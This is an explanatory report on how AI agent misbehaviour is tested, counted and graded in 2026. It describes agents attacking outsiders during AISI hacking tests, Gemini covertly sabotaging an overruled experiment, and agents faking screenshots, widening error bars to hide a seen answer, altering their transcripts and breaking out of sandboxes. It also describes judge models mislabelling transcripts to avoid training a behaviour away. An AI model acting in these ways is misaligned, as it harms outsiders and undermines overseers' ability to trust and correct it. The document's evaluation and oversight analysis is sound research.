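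A model wrote 100 scenarios, using guidance on the kinds of situation likely to produce the behaviour. Each put the agent in a difficult hacking test with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Most began with a summary of the agent's supposed earlier attempts, all of which had failed. One published example lists about twenty failed approaches, and its standing instructions include "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Souly and colleagues do not believe that the prompts encouraged attacks on outsiders. No prompt seems to have suggested such an attack, but reminding an agent with about twenty failures behind it not to give up does push it to look beyond the test.

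The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns and OpenAI's filters off. The most serious outcome was an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rate of such attempts as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, made no such attempt. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a false account, so a higher turn limit might have raised the rates.

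Souly and colleagues set aside the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing, and used the other 90 to represent the full range. At five runs each, that makes about 450 runs per model. If all the runs were independent, the interval for Astra would be about 25–34%. But five runs of the same scenario may well end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 90 independent results, and the interval would widen to 21–39%. Even then, Sol's would be 3–13%, so the gap between the models in these scenarios is too large to be chance.

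Help Net Security's headline fits only a smaller experiment. In the main one, the prompt listed certain networks as in scope, not including the public internet, but did not say that everything else was out of scope. The researchers then took the ten worst scenarios and added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). The four remaining attacks are harder to excuse than the earlier 26 because the prompt explicitly prohibited them.

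Astra often discussed the scope in its reasoning and sometimes attacked after classifying the target as out of scope. Its justifications included claims that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly prohibited it, and that no other route was left.

In the ten worst scenarios, Astra also asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for approval. No person answered Astra's requests in the simulation. A human operator could have refused them, so Astra's rate of crossing boundaries might be much lower with an attentive person in charge.

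OpenAI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its system card for Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent, and concludes that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. If both models ran the same tasks, the rates were about 0.06% and 0.13%.

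Both rankings can be right, because most coding tasks presumably have a legitimate solution, while AISI designed its scenarios so that the legitimate approaches had already failed. A model could be more careful than its predecessor in everyday programming and also more inventive when it gets stuck. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to a company that wants Astra to write code, though OpenAI was grading its own product, and AISI's are more relevant to anyone planning a hacking test.

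### Simulated workplaces

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also used Petri, but to simulate office work. They thought of situations in which an agent might do harm, then ran and adjusted them until they found a clear failure. They ran each finished scenario 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to judge the outcomes.

In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on a model, but the project lead tells it that the decision is final. In 11 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment and presented it as legitimate. In the transcript the researchers describe most fully, it admitted this only after the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 made a hidden change in one run, and ten other models made none in a total of 200 runs.

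The rates depend heavily on which actions the assessor counts. Many models blocked or altered the experiment without permission but told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs, so its rate is 65% for any unauthorised intervention but 0% for covert sabotage. Gemini's rates are 95% and 55%, respectively.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks the agent to clean up records that show a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Because the founder wanted these changes, they mainly measure harmful obedience, and assessors should not count them as unprompted behaviour. GPT-5.5 also made the opposite mistake in one run, acting without being asked. It passed information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer, and later warned investors after he had told it to stop taking actions.

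Twenty runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The interval for Gemini's 11 covert cases is 34–74%, and a model with none in 20 runs could still have a true rate of 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but are too few to rank models. A thousand runs of the same scenario would narrow the interval but would not remove a bigger obstacle to ranking, which is how the researchers searched for failures. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario that would lead it to sabotage.

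The study also gives a reason to check the models used as judges. Lynch and colleagues took 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other models to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that transcripts with this label would be used to train the behaviour away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the warning applied to the "compliant" label instead, its error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the consequences described in the prompt.

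GPT-5.5, the judge in the workplace scenarios, was wrong in 11.1% of calls with the original warning. The researchers chose transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so these error rates probably overstate the problem for most judging tasks. But models now do the counting for almost every rate in this field, and GPT-5.5 was also judging its own runs. Checking the judge against a sample labelled by hand is the obvious safeguard, and Souly and colleagues did check their judges against human review.

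### Live agents and replayed incidents

Some researchers look for failures nobody has thought of instead of measuring rates. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks in February 2026 trying to make live agents misbehave. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and took messages from people other than their owners, against OpenClaw's security advice.

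In one of the eleven case studies, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a password secret, and then to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. The researcher kept pressing and twice approved a drastic alternative, so the agent reset its email account. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone. The researcher's approval should not have counted, because she did not own the agent.

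The researchers could keep trying new approaches until something worked, so dividing the eleven cases by the number of conversations would not give a useful rate. One success is enough to show that a weakness exists. Someone writing test scenarios in advance would probably not have thought of an agent disabling its own email to protect a stranger's secret. Now that researchers have seen this behaviour, others can define it and measure how often it occurs.

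OpenAI did something similar with the long-running model that broke out of its sandbox. Its existing tests had missed the model's failures, so it built new tests from those failures. OpenAI found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training it to remember them helped it stay within limits for longer. It also reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Whether that link holds is the most important thing to know about a test of this kind, but OpenAI has published no rates that would let others check it.

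Rates from replayed incidents would also need careful comparison. An agent with a 10% chance of misbehaving in each of 100 situations will misbehave in about ten. If the developer rebuilds those ten situations and runs the same agent once in each, it will misbehave in about one, so it will seem 90% better although it has not changed. The developer can avoid this error by running the old model many times in the rebuilt situations and comparing the new model with that result. The error does not affect the share of bad actions that a monitor catches, which is what OpenAI's replay of its safeguards mainly measured.

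Tests based on past incidents also cover only failures that somebody has already noticed. AISI modelled its Astra simulation on its own incident in July, and it concluded in Help Net Security that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown. Souly and colleagues say they looked for one very specific type of behaviour, so a model that passed could still go out of scope in other ways.

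### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. It can bias the measured rate of boundary crossing in either direction. A model may behave better because it expects people to be watching, or worse because it thinks its victims aren't real.

Keeping a test secret from the agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

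In the Astra simulation, part of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may well reflect greater suspicion that the environment was simulated, rather than a greater willingness to attack real people. Astra correctly pointed out errors in the environment and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking. It pointed out such errors more often than Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Souly and colleagues cannot say how much of the increase is due to suspicion. They had tried to limit the problem by letting the auditor go back and replace a faulty result when the tested model noticed a mistake.

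Astra's suspicion that its targets were simulated is unlikely to explain all of its behavior. It often described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it attacked some targets that it had earlier called probably real. It also found faults that did not exist. In one run, it dismissed a string as fake for having 63 characters, when it had 64. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may have been using the simulation as an excuse, as Mythos 5 seems to have done when it published a malicious package on the real internet. Agents sometimes voice suspicion in real environments, as Mythos 5 did, so an assessor can't get a realistic rate just by discarding every run in which the model does so.

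The workplace study offers limited evidence on whether suspecting a test is connected to covert sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). Reliably detecting a true difference that small would take more than 500 runs of each kind. Lynch and colleagues also note that Gemini sabotaged covertly far more than any other model and suspected a test most often, so they cannot rule out a connection. Their count includes only suspicions that the model stated.

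An unrealistic scenario can distort a rate even if the model doesn't recognize it as a test. In the sabotage story, the agent has strong objections, its superiors have overruled it, the experiment starts that night, and there is an unguarded way to interfere. These conditions rarely occur together in real work. The study measures how often a model fails when they do, so estimating a rate for real use would also require knowing how often such situations arise. If a model failed in 55% of them, but only one session in 10,000 resembled them, it would fail this way about once in 18,000 sessions.

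### Why company surveys do not give a rate

Surveys of companies seem to avoid the problem of artificial scenarios because they ask about real use. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates carried out for Cequence Security. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the leaders' organisations, and 29% reported a measurable impact.

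The 65% is the share of firms where an agent went out of scope at least once, regardless of how many times the firm ran its agents. If each run has a chance p of going out of scope, a firm with n independent runs has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of at least one incident. That chance is 65% when p is about 1.05 divided by n. If each firm had 100 runs, agents would go out of scope in about 1% of them. If each had 100,000, it would be about one run in 95,000. The survey result is consistent with both rates, and a firm that uses agents heavily can be more likely to answer yes even if its agents behave better than average. AISI's finding of cheating in all of its cyber evaluations has the same limitation, because an evaluation counts if cheating occurred in a single run.

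Many respondents would also have had difficulty answering accurately. About 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days. These firms could have missed incidents, and respondents may have interpreted "out of scope" differently, so the true share of firms could be higher or lower than 65%.

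The survey is more useful for questions about firms themselves, such as how quickly they could respond. Of the respondents, 32.2% had automatic systems that could spot and stop such an action in minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.

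## Grading an incident and checking the published account

A survey like Cequence's gives the same weight to an agent that opened the wrong folder and one that broke into another company. Grading is meant to distinguish such incidents. METR and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) have each published a scale for this, but the scales measure different things, and both depend on facts that the companies involved often don't publish.

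### METR's two axes

METR grades each incident in its catalogue separately for overreach and deception. Overreach includes breaking out of a sandbox, getting round safeguards and using resources the agent was not meant to have (METR, 2026). Deception includes lying to users, discouraging them from looking into a falsehood, and choosing an approach because it is less likely to be detected.

An incident can involve a lot of deception and little intrusion, or the reverse. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes two cases from METR's research. In one, an agent faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that it had finished its task. In the other, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its estimate so that the result would not look "implausibly tight". Both agents tried to mislead the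 person checking their work, but neither description mentions a break-in.

Each axis has four tiers. METR sets the tier by the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the act. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring. At the top, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. The model Claude Opus 4.7 then places the incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

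These grades help people decide what defences to build, but they don't measure damage. An agent that deletes the only copy of a company's data, using a password it already has, could get a lower grade than one that breaks out of a sandbox to post something harmless.

Using Opus 4.7 as the grader is a small weakness. At least 21 of the catalogue's incidents come from Anthropic's reports on its own Claude models, and seven of those come from the report on Opus 4.7, so the model graded its own conduct. Other models have been unreliable judges when the result affected them or a closely related model. The effect is limited here because Opus 4.7 only decides where an incident falls within its tier.

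### What the catalogue contained in June 2026

As of June 2026, METR had catalogued 44 incidents. Eighteen came from its own tests of what models can do. METR chose these as the most interesting after quickly reviewing more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

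Anthropic publishes long system cards that describe incidents in enough detail to grade, so its large share does not mean that its agents behave worse than other companies'. A company that published nothing would not appear in the public part of the catalogue.

METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in the 44 incidents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if somebody had applied it. Secure AI Now described an agent that designed an attack program that deleted itself after running, but this does not remove the agent's actions from its transcript.

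An agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably never have reached the catalogue, so the finding that no agent did so doesn't show that none occurred. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

The events of July 2026 weaken it further. At Hugging Face, agents did alter their own transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues found that many more, at least 20% of the agents they studied, showed clear interest in tampering. Looser counts that included other ways of interfering with the scorer came to about 50%. The agents' technique could falsify later transcript entries, but it left the preparations visible and could not remove anything already recorded. Some agents also tried to force a reset of their working environments, which would have wiped their recent activity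 from the record. The investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but they could not rule it out for the following days, when agents took over more of OpenAI's own machines.

Nobody has yet documented an agent erasing the evidence of a serious incident. But METR's conclusion about routine monitoring now holds only if a monitor that relies on the transcript catches the agent's preparations, because the transcript may be false afterwards.

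### IST's warning levels

IST designed its schema to give early warning that people are losing control of AI systems. Its levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the means of control are fundamentally compromised). IST distinguishes indicators, behaviours that would be worrying if anybody saw them, from indications, documented cases of those behaviours. Deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without authorisation are indicators.

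To reach Level 2, an incident must have moved from a test environment into a production environment, meaning systems in real use, and several indications must point to the same indicator. In August 2026, IST put three cases at this level: the Hugging Face intrusion, the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, and the attacks on outsiders during AISI's tests. Their shared indicator was unauthorised acquisition of resources. IST also noted that in all three cases some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet.

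The second condition makes sense for a warning system but is awkward for grading a single incident. IST labels each of the three cases as one indication, so the convergence seems to be between cases. If so, an incident could move up a level because something similar happened at another company. The levels are also broad. The AISI case has the same rating as the other two, although IST considers it the most concerning because it combined unauthorised access with deception and the manipulation of a real person.

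### Two cases on both scales

The gym booking and the Hugging Face intrusion show how the scales differ. IST rated the Hugging Face intrusion Level 2, and the other grades below are illustrative.

| | Gym booking | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| METR, overreach | Lower middle: the agent used a flaw in the booking software to cancel another member's place | High, but below the top tier: agents broke through security at more than one organisation |
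| METR, deception | Bottom: the agent reported the cancellation itself | Middle: agents falsified records to fool a scorer and disguised malicious code |
| IST | Unclear, arguably Level 2 | Level 2 |

The Hugging Face incident falls below METR's top tier for overreach because there is little sign that the agents resisted being shut out. When their access stopped working on 13 July, one agent considered making itself a new token and then wrote that it would wait. Another assumed that the service was overloaded, and a third posted on the message board that the route no longer worked. This evidence is only modestly reassuring, because most of the agents, including the main coordinators, had already stopped running the day before.

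METR's overreach axis puts the two cases far apart, as most people would, but IST's schema might not. The gym's booking system was in real use, so the incident meets the first condition for Level 2. Bypassing the booking window and cancelling a stranger's reservation could count as two indications of the same indicator, if a place in a Pilates class counts as a resource. IST might well reject that reading, but neither of its two conditions refers to scale or harm.

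A more important difference is that METR grades how far an agent *knowingly* went out of scope, while IST's conditions don't cover what the agent knew. In July, Anthropic said of its three break-ins that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of an exercise, which would be a reason for a low METR overreach grade or none. In September it found that the models had been reckless, which should raise the grade, most clearly for Mythos 5, even though the acts had not changed. The IST level would be the same under either explanation. An assessor who has no transcript can therefore use IST's scale, but will often have to guess the METR grade.

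Neither scale measures harm, so an assessor should record it separately, along with whether it can be undone and whether it is spreading to other organisations or countries. The attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's tests did no known harm, because a maintainer rejected the code. The attempt still deserves a high grade on either scale, since another maintainer may be less careful.

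### Checking a company's account

An incident's grade can't be more reliable than the account it is based on. Before relying on the grade, a reader should check whether the account gives the exact model and version and the agent's full instructions, explains the root cause, and shows who chose the evidence and what was left out.

Few published accounts include enough detail to check them. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a Manifold Security ledger that by 30 October 2026 covered 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. By Manifold's count, 24% of the incidents (about 14) had a fully disclosed root cause, and 12% (about seven) came with the exact model and version. Companies had not fully disclosed 92% of what Manifold calls core details, such as the system prompt and the reasoning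 settings. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days.

Manifold is an AI cybersecurity company, so it benefits if customers think developers tell them too little. It also decided what counts as full disclosure. But its low figure for how often accounts name the exact model is plausible, and the omission matters a great deal. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, the model's immediate successor declined to go ahead far more often. Customers who read only that "Claude" was involved can't tell whether the model they use is likely to do the same.

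The figure for root causes may even be too high. Anthropic's July disclosure correctly named the configuration error as a cause, but six more weeks of work showed that it was only part of the explanation. A company that has truly established the cause within weeks has either had a simple incident or run many experiments, and its account should show which.

Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". That figure counts from the agent's action, not from its discovery, so it doesn't show that companies withhold what they know. Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after its model sent it, and disclosed it 11 days later. The Next Web reports that the January 2026 incident went undiscovered until August, and Anthropic disclosed it in September. In both cases most of the delay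 came before discovery, so better monitoring would have shortened it more than greater openness. A good account gives the dates of both the action and its discovery. AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed the problem, and IST judged the report the most comprehensive of the three disclosures it reviewed.

The ledger also omits incidents that companies have found but kept private, so the true delay is probably longer.

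On 10 August, Casar and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic a letter with good questions for testing an account. They asked what prompts and scoring incentives each test used, when Anthropic had contacted the affected companies, and why its evaluation partner had not detected the incidents. They also asked whether Anthropic believed it had found every unauthorised action and, if so, on what basis. Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident that month.

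Their sharpest question was why the models' written reasoning should be enough to support Anthropic's July explanation, given the company's own research on how much such reasoning leaves out. They asked whether Anthropic had rerun the incidents with changed facts or examined the models' internal activity. Anthropic published both kinds of test a month later and changed its explanation based on the results.

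Accounts also change after publication. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several revisions to accounts of the intrusion. For example, OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later that the AISI incident was a separate matter. Dubach does not think these changes discredit the reports, since companies learn more as they investigate. But he argues that each correction should carry a date so that readers can see what was known when. Without dates, readers can't easily explain discrepancies between sources. Two days after AISI's incident report appeared, IST wrote that there were 17 unsanctioned actions, whereas the report gives 19. Either a later revision or a mistake would explain the difference.

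### How independent was the Hugging Face inquiry?

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research is the most detailed outside account of any incident so far, but it does less well on these checks than readers might expect from its length, mostly because of terms OpenAI set.

The outside report names one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 95% of the attackers ran on the other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls that one an "internal-only research model prototype", and OpenAI removed some details of its training and use from the outside report. Wijk and colleagues summarize the agents' instructions only briefly, but they report that the prompt told agents they would fail if they used any route other than the intended flaw. The agents therefore had some reason to expect a strict scorer, although the specific check they expected did not exist.

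OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair, but the answer moves some of the blame to the people who built the test. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

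The period was also limited to 26 June–13 July. That left out both the message boards agents had been using during training since May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI chose the evidence, though the investigators could ask for more and tested how complete it was. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

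OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators replaced the rest with labeled paraphrases. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is a valuable safeguard because readers couldn't otherwise judge how much the redactions mattered, but it can't cover questions the investigators weren't allowed to ask. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

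Critics argued that a review on these terms should not be called independent. The company under review could edit the result, and it decides whether to invite the same reviewers to examine the next incident, so they have a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be. Some compared this unfavourably with air accident investigations, which don't need the airline's permission. One objected that the agents had learned to coordinate before the period under review, and that the investigators should have withdrawn if they couldn't have the earlier transcripts.

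The investigators concede part of this. METR took no payment from OpenAI, apart from free use of its models for the analysis. But Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from giving outsiders access, and that this affected "judgment calls" they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their claims and conclusions. They also say that OpenAI was forthcoming and that its decision to let researchers into a live investigation sets a strong precedent.

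The defence is convincing about what the report includes. A company with full control over the text would hardly have allowed the finding that agents knew Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway. Withdrawing would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The criticism is stronger about what the report leaves out, since it excludes questions on which OpenAI had most to lose. The report is not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings and helped it identify improvements, but it hired those advisers itself.

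Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But that assessment was planned, and a company has more to protect when state attorneys general have told it to preserve its records, as IST reports they told OpenAI after the intrusion.

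### What a full inquiry would need

METR had set out its own standard the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In a full inquiry, investigators would establish what happened, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts that narrower inquiries can come first, because they give the public basic facts sooner.

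The Hugging Face inquiry was one of these narrower ones, as a comparison with METR's list shows.

| What METR's proposal asks for | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts or working environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
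| Retraining with parts of the data removed | None |

The missing items are the ones that could reveal the cause. They are also expensive and involve trade secrets, so few developers are likely to offer them unless required to.

The reporting laws in force at the end of 2026 are limited in scope. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophe has begun. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk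 of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The Hugging Face intrusion might fit that last part. It happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. However, the agents were mostly trying to deceive a scorer, and it is debatable whether that is the same as deceiving OpenAI. The false tip in Philadelphia and the gym booking would almost certainly not qualify.

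The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so an attack that a maintainer stops in time may not count. Reports under the Act and under California's law go to officials, and California exempts the reports it receives from its public records law. A developer can therefore meet its legal duty without telling the public which model was involved or what its instructions were.
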